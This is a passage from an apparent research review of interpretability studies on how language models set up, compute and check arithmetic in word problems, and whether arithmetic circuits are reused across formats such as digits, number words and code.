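Training the output projections worked almost as well as training everything. The table has no row for training the MLPs or the other attention matrices instead, so the experiment can't show that the output projections are special. Another set of a few billion weights might have done as well.

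Shao and Wu also disabled each type of matrix in some of the layers of a 32B model. The model could still hold a sensible conversation without the output projections in those layers, but Shao and Wu don't report how well it did mathematics. Their results therefore show where one can efficiently add a habit of long reasoning, but give much less evidence about which parts the model needs to solve a problem.

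*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that such training acts through a single module. After reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, the outputs of both the attention blocks and the MLPs had drifted gradually across the layers. But this drift is in activations, and a change in one module's weights can shift the activations of every module after it.

### Critical layers and an even spread

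Nepal and colleagues found one critical layer in Qwen and two in Llama, while Christ and colleagues found math-specific weights in roughly equal numbers throughout the model. MathNeuro selects weights separately in each layer, which partly explains the even spread. It can't be the whole explanation, because Armstrong and colleagues ranked neurons across the whole model and still found code neurons spread fairly evenly.

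But counting components doesn't measure how much the model depends on them. Suppose each of a model's 32 layers has 1,000 weights that handle numbers. If 31 of the layers do similar work and can replace one another, removing any one of them has little effect. If only the remaining layer adds two numbers together, removing it makes the model fail most word problems. The weights would be evenly spread across the layers, but removing one layer at a time would reveal a single critical layer. Deleting random portions of the 32,000 weights would remove some from every layer at once, so it could easily produce the steady loss that Shomali and colleagues observed.

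A layer can therefore contribute to mathematics without being critical. The same may be true of factual recall. Nepal and colleagues found no critical layer for it, but it got worse when Merullo and colleagues edited three layers together.

The output-projection hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the other results. Removing all the attention heads in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which also removes the effect of that layer's output projection, did little harm, whereas removing the layer's MLP was very damaging. Merullo and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues also lowered GSM8K scores substantially by changing only MLPs. In the models tested, then, mathematical performance can't depend on the output projections alone. The hypothesis could still be right about which weights change most usefully when a model learns to write long solutions.

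## Word problems: setting up the calculation, carrying it out and checking it

Several of the damaged models still planned a solution correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, so planning and calculating probably depend on partly different components. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the two abilities separately in undamaged models. They distinguish formulation (turning the story into an expression) from computation (finding its value).

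### Scoring the expression and the result

The researchers turned each GSM8K problem into four tasks. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes:

| Task | What the model reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The story | 10 |
| Computation | "What is the value of 12 × (50/60)?" | 10 |
| Formulation with numbers | The story | 12 × (50/60) |
| Formulation with symbols | The story, with $x an hour and y minutes | x × (y/60) |

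The models tested were instruction-tuned Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. When they had to answer directly, they were much better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. Llama-3 8B got 45.7% of the symbolic expressions right, Qwen2.5 7B got 61.5% and Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8%.

Cheng and colleagues then let the models write out their steps. Accuracy rose by the following numbers of percentage points:

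| Task | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Computation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Formulation with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Formulation with symbols | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Written steps therefore help mainly with computation. Llama-3 8B gained 64.8 points on the original problems when it wrote out steps, so it can have solved at most 35.2% of them without steps. A low score on direct answers is poor evidence that a model doesn't understand the problems.

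But the comparison somewhat understates the models' skill at computation. A model writes an expression such as (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 one token at a time and can use what it has already written. To answer 18 directly, it has to do three calculations before it writes anything. On SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, even the 1B and 3B Llama models were good at computation, often better than at formulation. The models' main weakness seems to be doing several calculations at once.

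The symbolic task may also understate how well a model can set up a calculation. When Llama-3 8B wrote out its steps, it got 56.7% of the symbolic expressions right but solved at least 64.8% of the original problems. For some problems, it could evidently choose the right calculations but not combine them into one formula with letters in place of numbers.

### Moving the operation without the numbers

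Cheng and colleagues wrote 3,600 short problems with one or two operations and had the models answer directly, to test whether the two abilities use different layers. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the two-operation problems, so the results for that model cover only one-operation problems.

Take one problem in which somebody has 5 apples and buys 3, and another in which somebody has 11 and eats 7. The answers are 5 + 3 = 8 and 11 − 7 = 4. The researchers ran the model on the second problem and replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the last position, with the stream from the first problem. The answer depends on what the stream contains at that layer:

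- If it contains nothing specific to the first problem yet, the answer should still be 4.
- If it contains the operation but not the numbers, the model should add 11 and 7 and answer 18.
- If it contains the numbers or the result as well, the answer should be 8.

In Llama-3 8B, the probability of 18 began to rise at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell at layer 15, as the numbers 5 and 3 arrived. By layer 18, where the MLPs begin to compute the result, the model gave 8 a probability close to 1. The rise of 18 is the most informative part because 18 is not the answer to either problem, so the model must have combined the operation from one with the numbers from the other.

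A second version used letters in the source problem, so there were no numbers to transfer. When the researchers patched from a story about x − y into one about 5 + 3, the model became more likely to answer 2 than 8. This also worked when the two stories had nothing in common, and with multiplication and division.

The order was the same in the other two models. The operation appeared around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and 29 to 32 in Qwen2.5 14B, and computation began a few layers later. Llama brings in the numbers and computes the result in the same layers as it does for bare sums.

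This is strong evidence that the operation and the numbers reach the last position separately. It doesn't show where the model identifies "buys" as meaning addition. That may happen earlier, at the position of "buys" itself, and the attention heads in layers 13 and 14 may only move the result to the last position.

### Planning more than one step

Choosing one of four operations is also much easier than planning a GSM8K solution. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) study longer problems in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B and divide Cheng and colleagues' two stages into four: stripping away the details of the story, planning the operations, inserting the numbers, and computing.

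To locate planning, they used pairs of problems, one of which has an extra clause that requires an extra operation. They gave the model the longer problem with a written solution that leaves out the extra step. They then replaced the residual stream at the last token of that solution with the one from the shorter problem, for which the solution is complete. If the stream contains the plan, the model should stop and give its answer. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full transfer, the effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. In similar experiments with problems that differed only in their numbers, the main change came at layer 40, so here too the operations seem to come before the numbers.

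Qu and Gomes also looked for the attention heads involved in planning, using problems with an irrelevant clause that had misled the model. In layers 23 to 36, they found 297 heads whose attention to that clause pushed the model towards or away from using it. When they disabled these heads, the model solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had solved before, compared with 98% when they disabled 297 random heads from other layers.

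Two annotators read 60 of the failed solutions for each group of heads, without knowing which heads were disabled. With the selected heads disabled, 91% of the failures involved wrong or missing operations in a problem that the model had read correctly. With the random heads disabled, only 10% did, and the rest were misreadings and arithmetic slips. The experiment is more informative than a drop in GSM8K accuracy alone because it shows which kind of error the model made.

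But the 297 heads are about a third of the heads in those 14 layers, and the random heads came from outside those layers. The result is good evidence that planning depends on those layers, but weaker evidence that it depends on these particular heads.

### Checking a sum

A model that can set up a calculation and carry it out may still accept a wrong result. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models, each with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, to judge whether short solutions were valid. For example, a solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 but conclude that Jane has 13 apples. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of such cases correctly, and the other three models averaged between 86% and 99%.

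When the solution repeated its mistake and concluded that Jane has 16 apples, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right only 12% of the time, and the other models also did poorly. But all four models always got the sum right when they had to complete it themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the calculated result with those of the final answer. These "consistency heads" respond differently to mismatched numbers, such as 16 and 13, than to matching ones, but they don't distinguish a repeated error, 16 and 16, from the correct pair, 13 and 13. This explains why models can miss an error that appears in both places. When the researchers patched six of these heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B with activations from a solution whose numbers didn't match, the model became much better at rejecting the repeated error.

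The components that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers, and a linear probe could recover the correct result only there. Information moves only upwards through the layers within a single forward pass, so the middle layers finish comparing the numbers before the correct sum is available.

The researchers closed this gap by copying information from a high layer to a low one. All the results in their problems lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can be wrong. After "5 + 8 = 1", the upper layers should predict a 3. The researchers added the residual stream from layer 22 at that position to layer 1 at the next position, where the text has a 6. The checking components could then presumably detect the conflict between 3 and 6.

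Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points. An answer counted as accurate only if the model rejected the wrong solution and accepted a correct version of it, so the model can't have improved by rejecting everything. However, the study covers only sums of two single-digit numbers, and the models judged solutions they had not written.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that a model's internal state contains information about errors in its own solutions that the model does not use. They trained probes on bare three-digit sums to predict, at the "=", whether Gemma 2 2B was about to get the first digit of the result wrong. The best probes were over 90% accurate on these sums and, without retraining, about 85% accurate on addition steps in written GSM8K solutions. The model's state at "=" must be similar in both settings, which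 fits Naganna and colleagues' finding that arithmetic neurons are reused.

The probe correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but when the researchers asked the model to redo them, it fixed at most 21.

### One token and many tokens

When a model writes down a result that its upper layers have computed, the result goes back in at the first layer, where every later step can use it. The bridge in the checking experiment has much the same effect. Writing down results also makes the components harder to locate, because most circuit studies score a single token, while a GSM8K solution can have a hundred or more.

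In the library problem, the model chooses addition when it writes "23 +", calculates when it reaches the "=", and uses the 68 again a line later. A search at the "=" can find the components that calculate but may miss those that chose the operation, because the plus sign is already in the text by then.

Small amounts of damage also add up over the tokens of a solution, as they do over several calculations in a row. If a solution has 100 tokens and any mistake ruins it, lowering the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 99% cuts the share of problems solved from 90% to 37%. On a test with one-token answers, the same damage would lower the score by less than one percentage point. A search based on GSM8K scores could therefore select weights that help slightly with every token but have no specific role in arithmetic.

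*An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens* (Rai and Yao, 2024) was an early attempt to study whole solutions. Rai and Yao collected the neurons in Llama2-7B that were most active during GSM8K problems, and from these GPT-4 selected 113 that promote tokens related to arithmetic reasoning. More than half of the 113 promote connecting words such as "then" and "therefore", and only two relate to subtraction.

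Adding random noise to these neurons' output vectors cut GSM8K accuracy from 16.8% to 4.5%, while doing the same to 113 random neurons cut it to 11.4%. This suggests the neurons matter, but the method selects them by the words they promote, so a selected neuron may help the model write "+" without helping it add.

Rai and Yao also found that activating the neurons is not enough to produce correct answers. When the solved examples in the prompt contained nonsense such as "21 − 15 = Dawson", the neurons were about as active as before, but accuracy fell to 7.6%. The noise test didn't work on Llama3-8B, where disturbing just 10 to 20 random neurons reduced accuracy from 45.2% to under 2%.

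### Carries on the page

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, examined written steps more directly. The study follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through three stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from preferences between answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Dalton tested each stage on additions with two, four and six digits:

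| Stage | Direct answer, % correct | With written steps, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.1 | 84.1 |
| Preferences | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.9 | 93.1 |

Only the gain in the last row is statistically significant, and it is not significantly larger than the gain in the first row. The scores also exclude problems where the model never finished writing, which happened often with six-digit sums after the final stage.

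Dalton gave each version of the model solutions written by another, to separate skill at writing good steps from skill at using them. On 100 sums, the imitation-stage model scored 89% when it continued from its own solutions and 96% when it continued from the final model's. The final model scored 91% with the imitation-stage model's solutions and 95% with its own. Later training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

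Both models could solve nearly all of these sums without any steps, but the written solutions sometimes caused them to give wrong answers. Dalton took ten problems that both models could solve directly and gave them a solution to each with a wrong answer. The imitation-stage model repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final model did so seven times. This resembles the validation gap, because the models often repeated a written result instead of one they could compute.

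Dalton then looked for the carries inside the model. Probes at the end of the prompt identified whether a column would receive a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. But patching in activations from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. A method that learns which directions to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases.

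Dalton got a clearer effect by preventing later tokens from attending to two consecutive statements, one that produces a carry and one that uses it. This lowered the final model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair of statements lowered it to 78.6%. Hiding only the statement that uses the carry lowered accuracy little more than hiding a random statement did, perhaps because the model could still get the carry from the previous statement.

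The effect extended beyond the carry to other digits. Still, when a model writes out its addition, part of the working is in the text, so a search for the neurons or weights that store the carry may miss that part.

In a smaller experiment on four-digit subtraction, Dalton measured how much hiding each statement changed the model's later predictions. Hiding statements about borrowing had a larger effect after the two later stages than after imitation, but the difference was smaller than for carries in addition. Dalton did not repeat the carry interventions for borrowing, so the study provides much less evidence about how the model subtracts.

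When Dalton interrupted a model's written additions and asked for the final answer, accuracy was often high at the start, fell sharply once the model had written a few steps, and recovered near the end. A component search run halfway through a solution could therefore give a different result from one run at the end of the prompt, even for the same sum.

### Which requirements have a known location

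The evidence is much better for some requirements of a word problem than for others:

| Requirement | What researchers have located | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | In Llama-3.3-70B, probes at the answer position lose the names in the story by layer 22 | The components that work out how the quantities relate |
| Choosing one operation | In Llama-3 8B, the operation reaches the last position at layers 13 and 14 | Where the model infers it from the story |
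| Planning several operations | In Llama-3.3-70B, a band of layers and 297 heads within it | A comparison with other heads in the same layers |
| Calculating | In Llama-3 8B, MLPs from layer 18 on | How the model does several calculations in one pass |
| Checking | In four small models, heads that compare written numbers | Components that check a result by recalculating it |
| Writing steps | In Llama2-7B, neurons that favour connecting words and operators | Components that keep track of intermediate results |
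| Formatting the answer | No separate components | A search that varies only the format |

The clearest separation is between choosing an operation and calculating, because Cheng and colleagues could transfer one without the other in the same model. But this evidence comes from problems with a single operation and no written steps. For GSM8K as people normally use it, only planning has comparable causal evidence, mainly from a model about nine times as large.

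## Whether arithmetic circuits carry over to other formats and tasks

The components researchers found with prompts like "23 + 45 =" matter for wider mathematics only if models also use them when the sum is presented in another form. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether models do so by comparing the components used for different formats and tasks.

### Sums, stories and code

Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models the same calculations in symbols, as one-step word problems and as Python code. The format made a large difference to multiplication. These are the percentages of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right:

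| Model | Symbols | Word problems | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 49.0 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 65.3 | 96.9 |

All three models did best in Python, and the smallest solved more than three times as many multiplications there as in symbols. A model that can multiply in one format but not in another may use different neurons for each, or it may use the same neurons but fail to give them the right inputs.

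Naganna and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons separately for each operation and format, using 100 prompts that the model answers correctly. They looked only at the last position and, in Llama-3-8B, only at layers 16 to 31. Linear probes could first decode most of the answers at layer 19 in every format.

The three rankings overlapped most when each included about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when the lists were longer. This suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons and differ in the less important ones. If they shared only a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap should have kept growing, because longer lists overlap more by chance.

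The researchers then kept only the shared neurons and set the other MLP neurons in these layers to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought the faithfulness score close to the full model's, while multiplication and division needed more. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

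All of this left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so the model could still process stories and code differently and bring the numbers to the last position. Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down Llama-3-8B, which failed on word problems and code, lacked most of the early movement of information needed to do this, so the two results are compatible.

Naganna and colleagues tested calculations that a model gets right in one format and wrong in another. For example, it might answer 14 × 23 correctly in Python but not in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, but copying from code gave less consistent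 results. Copying random neurons' activations repaired almost no failures.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But the probes can read the answer at layer 19, and the copied activations come from layers 16 to 31, so in most of those layers the patch may simply supply an answer that the successful run already has. The failed run can use such an answer only if the late neurons have much the same effect in both formats. That is a real finding, but it doesn't show where the failed run went wrong. The model could have lost one of the numbers at layer 12, and the patch would still have repaired the output. Copying only activations from before layer 19 would be a harder test.

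Feucht and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they patched from plain sums into questions about months, because the model still had to turn the sum into a month. This makes their evidence for a reusable adder stronger, although it comes from one model.

The shared neurons also tend to respond to similar number patterns in all three formats, though on average only 30.6% of them fit exactly the same types of pattern in every format.

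### Numbers in words

Models do much worse at arithmetic when the numbers are written as words instead of digits, as de Varda, Pandey and colleagues found in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026). They tested 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers. Each problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Every prompt began with one solved example in the same format.

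To find the neurons involved, the researchers swapped plus and minus signs, changing 44 + 22 to 44 − 22, for example, and recorded the model's answer to each version. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last position pushes the model towards its answer to the original problem. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it also works in formats where the model usually fails.

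The 1% of neurons with the highest scores on digits form what de Varda and colleagues call the numeric circuit. They compared it with the top 1% for each of the other formats:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the numeric circuit | Approximate share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
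| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random selections of 1% would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is far above chance. The formats rank in the same order by overlap as by accuracy. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 in Italian was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 13 models.

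De Varda and colleagues also asked whether the numeric circuit predicts which individual problems a model will solve. For each problem in words, they added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit and called the total the loading. Problems that the model solved usually had a higher loading. In English, the correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38.

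The models almost never got the answer right when their loading on the numeric circuit was low. They succeeded more often when it was high, but the outcome was also harder to predict. Failing to use the circuit therefore predicts a wrong answer better than using it predicts a right one. This makes sense if the circuit does only part of the necessary work, since the model also has to read the number words and write the result. Some of the asymmetry also comes from low accuracy, because a model that gets 7% of Italian problems right fails on nearly all of them, which makes its failures easy to predict.

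When the researchers actually patched the numeric circuit instead of using attribution patching's approximation, the circuit's effect on the answer was still positively correlated with success in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format. Difficulty could still explain part of the correlation, because problems with three numbers may be harder to solve and models may also use the circuit less cleanly on them.

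The model's uncertainty about its next token is a much simpler predictor of mistakes than the circuit's loading, and in Llama-3.1-8B it accounted for more of the variation in success. The figures were 11.9% for uncertainty and 11.0% for the loading in English, 20.4% and 5.3% in Spanish, and 11.1% and 6.0% in Italian. The loading did match or beat two probes that the researchers had trained on numeric problems to predict correctness.

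### Why the two results seem to disagree

Naganna and colleagues found a shared core of neurons that is almost sufficient for the late part of the computation. De Varda and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the top neurons change when digits are replaced with English words. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The form of the answer may affect whether a circuit carries over. In Naganna and colleagues' prompts, the answer is always a single-token numeral, whether the question is a sum, a story or code. After "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", the model presumably has to begin with a word such as "sixty". A late neuron that promotes "66" over "67" may not help much in writing "sixty", although Yu and Ananiadou did find one that promotes both "8" and "eight".

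The results also depend on which layers each team searched. Naganna and colleagues selected neurons in each layer from the middle of the network on, where calculation takes place. De Varda and colleagues ranked neurons across all the layers, so their list could include neurons that handle number words. The two teams tested their neurons differently as well. A low overlap between two formats doesn't contradict a successful keep-only test, because the neurons common to both formats can do most of the calculating even if they are only a quarter of the total.

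I find the most interesting difference to be how the studies filtered answers, because de Varda and colleagues have evidence that this matters. Naganna and colleagues used only prompts that the model answers correctly, while de Varda and colleagues also included wrong answers, so the typical model's "Italian circuit" comes mostly from failed attempts.

In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues built one numeric circuit from 1,600 problems that the model solves and another from 400 that it doesn't. Loading on the first circuit correlated with success on problems in English at 0.38, compared with −0.05 for the second. The second circuit may be somewhat less reliable because it was built from fewer problems, but 400 is a reasonable number, so the model probably does something different when it gets a problem wrong.

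They also drew a new sample for each format in which 80% of the answers were right. In these samples, the circuit from any format predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. For example, a circuit from Italian words predicted success on digits. We would expect this if the model has shared mechanisms for arithmetic but doesn't always use them. The obvious next step would be to compute the overlap on correct answers only.

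The two accounts of failure are therefore more similar than they sound. If a shared neuron stays inactive on an Italian sum, Naganna and colleagues would say it is in the wrong state, while de Varda and colleagues would say the model has failed to engage it.

### Circuits for sums, spelling and grammar

A circuit could transfer between formats only because both prompts contain numbers. Kisako and colleagues tested for this by including tasks that have numbers but no calculation, and tasks that involve only language. They studied five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. For each of ten tasks, they took the 2.5% of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most as the circuit, then measured how well it performed on the other nine tasks.

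These are some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B. "First step" is the task of finding the part of an expression to calculate first, and "agreement" is the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are":

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Word problems | Spelling out a sum | First step | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
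| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| First step | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for sums written in digits and in words are almost interchangeable. This does not necessarily contradict de Varda and colleagues' findings, because the two studies compared different units. Two formats can use the same MLP blocks and connections while relying on different neurons inside them. Kisako and colleagues' sums were also easier, with no number above 50. Qwen3-8B got 77.2% of them right in words, so its circuit for words came mostly from successful calculations.

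The circuits for arithmetic and grammar are separate. The circuits for sums score about zero on grammatical agreement, and 0.04 and 0.05 on a task about the structure of short sentences. The agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums written in digits. This is roughly how well an unrelated circuit can do, so scores near 0.24 shouldn't count as evidence of reuse.

By that standard, working out which part of an expression comes first seems to have little to do with calculating its value. The circuit for sums scores 0.36 on the first-step task, barely above the agreement circuit's 0.31, and the first-step circuit does no better on sums than the agreement circuit. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may solve 2 * 1 + 3 by computing several terms at once, rather than in steps as a person would.

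Scoring only the first token of each answer accounts for some of this pattern. When the researchers scored the whole expression "2 * 5" instead of just the "2", most of the grammar circuits did worse on the first-step task.

The word problems come from GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. The sums circuit scores 0.80 on them, the circuit for spelling out a sum scores 0.78, and the circuit for the reverse task, turning words into a formula, scores 0.82. Spelling out a sum requires no calculation, so the sums circuit's score is not clear evidence that arithmetic components are reused. Much of what transfers may be the handling of numbers rather than arithmetic. A circuit for word problems may also merge several mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' circuit for sums and boxes did.

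The models were also bad at these problems when they had to answer immediately. Accuracy ranged from 11.4% in Llama-3.1-8B to 36.8% in two Qwen models, compared with 66.6% to 96.0% for sums written in digits. Faithfulness can still be high because it measures a preference between two answers, one for the original problem and one for a version with different numbers. A model could use the size of the numbers to favour the more plausible answer without being able to solve either version. Kisako and colleagues treat GSM-Plus only as a point of reference.

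The transfer from sums to word problems also varied widely between models, from 0.29 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.86 in Qwen3-1.7B.

### Is there a mathematics module?

If arithmetic components serve many formats, they might belong to a larger set of neurons that a model uses for mathematics and perhaps for all formal reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such sets in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights, the largest models in this line of work.

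The study's 46 tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The division comes from neuroscience, where each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain. Formal reasoning covers nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on code and simple algorithms.

Each item is a pair of similar problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The model gets credit only if it prefers the right answer to the wrong one in both problems, so guessing would score 25%. For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of the MLP neurons that support the right answer, which is about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per model. Like Naganna and colleagues, they kept only problems that the model solves.

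The neurons found on two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. While the model worked on one task, the researchers replaced the activations of neurons found on another task with those from the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. For formal reasoning, the losses were 32.0 and 3.0 points.

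Those figures pool arithmetic, logic and code, so they don't measure how closely the three are connected. The 20 formal-reasoning tasks make 190 pairs, of which 63 match tasks of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks, and 127 mix types. The average overlap across all the pairs was 14.2%. The average would be roughly the same if same-type pairs overlapped by 37% and mixed pairs by only 3.1%, which is no more than formal reasoning overlaps with the other domains. The tasks would then form three small groups rather than a single formal-reasoning module.

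Han and colleagues write that mathematics shares substantially more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. Grouping the tasks automatically by neuron overlap also came close to reproducing the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

But some of the code tasks contain arithmetic. In one, the model must work out what a function returns when it multiplies 4 by 4 and adds 3. Others only require looking up an item in a list. A link between code and arithmetic could come from the calculation in the first kind of task, even if the two share no broader skill.

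Logic would be a better comparison, since a statement like "All chefs are doctors" requires no calculation. Han and colleagues report no separate average for arithmetic and logic. The best evidence on whether the two share components is still Merullo and colleagues' edit of OLMo-2 7B, which damaged arithmetic but left logic intact. This suggests that they rely on separate components.

#### How much depends on the cut-off

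The boundaries between domains are sharp only among the most important neurons. This table gives the overlap averaged over all six models and the loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Loss within a domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
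| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Chance explains only a small part of the 10.2% overlap between domains at the widest cut-off, so many moderately important neurons must serve all kinds of tasks. Tasks seem to have a specialised core within a large shared pool of neurons, a much looser arrangement than "module" suggests.

The losses also depend heavily on what replaces the neurons' activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, using activations from a problem with a different answer, which push the model towards a mistake, lowered the formal reasoning score by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their average activation lowered it by only 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2. The losses in other domains also shrank, from 2.7 points to 0.6 and 0.7, so the neurons are still specialised. But the six models average 85% on formal reasoning, so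 a loss of 6 to 8 points would leave most of that ability in place.

Han and colleagues checked whether the domains simply reflect the vocabulary of the prompts. A standard measure of sentence similarity reproduced the four domains much less well, with an agreement of 0.39. They also ran the search on GPT-2 small, which fails the reasoning tasks, and found neurons that separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Neither check rules out that the domains partly reflect the kind of answer each task has. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number and many physical ones in a word like "floats", so neurons at the last position may specialise partly in the kind of token that comes next.

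#### A weaker separation in smaller models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had earlier found much less order. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, with five that need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, in five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they found the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance.

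The median overlap was 0.15 between two language-form tasks, 0.11 between two reasoning or knowledge tasks, and 0.11 between tasks from different groups, so the tasks hardly grouped by overlap. The grouping appeared only when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness was then 0.11 and 0.14 within the two groups, and 0.01 and 0.05 between them.

Model size and circuit size may each explain part of the contrast with Han and colleagues. To keep 85% of performance, a circuit has to include many connections of minor importance, and the separation that Han and colleagues found fades as they include more neurons. Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit contained every MLP block in the model, so at the level of whole blocks, it is true but uninformative that the same MLPs help to add numbers and choose verbs.

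In Llama-3 8B, they compared the circuit for bare calculations such as "25 + 3 =" with the one for "greater than", which they found using sentences about the years of a war. The two circuits overlapped no more with each other than with the circuits for unrelated tasks. If the model had a general mathematics module, the two should have overlapped more. Naganna and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues found a narrower kind of reuse, in which a model can use the same components whenever a task needs a particular calculation, whether the task is a sum, a short story or a question about the calendar.

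## Why the two kinds of search return different components

A search can find a component only if the component behaves differently on the two sides of the researchers' comparison. Most concept-level studies compare two nearly identical prompts, while MathNeuro compares two bodies of text. These are the main cases:

| Study | Parts searched | Prompts | Contrast | Intervention | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
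| Hanna and colleagues ("greater than") | Heads, MLP blocks | Sentences about the years of a war | Start year changed to 01 | Path patching | Probability of valid minus invalid years |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Attention and MLP blocks | One calculation, in digits or words | Different numbers | Activation patching | Probabilities of the two results |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Heads, MLP blocks, neurons | "226 − 68 =" | Another random calculation | Activation patching, ablation | Faithfulness, accuracy |
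| Naganna and colleagues | MLP neurons | Sums, one-step stories, code | Matched prompt with another result | Attribution patching, then activation patching | Probabilities of the two results |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | 46 tasks, including sums | 86 + 15 changed to 86 + 16 | Attribution patching, ablation | Logit difference, accuracy |
| Cheng and colleagues | Residual stream, layer by layer | One-step stories | Different operation and numbers | Activation patching | Probability of each possible answer |
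| Christ and colleagues | Single weights | GSM8K or MATH | Reading or general-knowledge questions | Deleting or scaling weights | Accuracy on both kinds of test |
| Shomali and colleagues | Single weights | GSM8K in four languages | The same, in each language | Deleting or scaling weights | Accuracy on both kinds of test |

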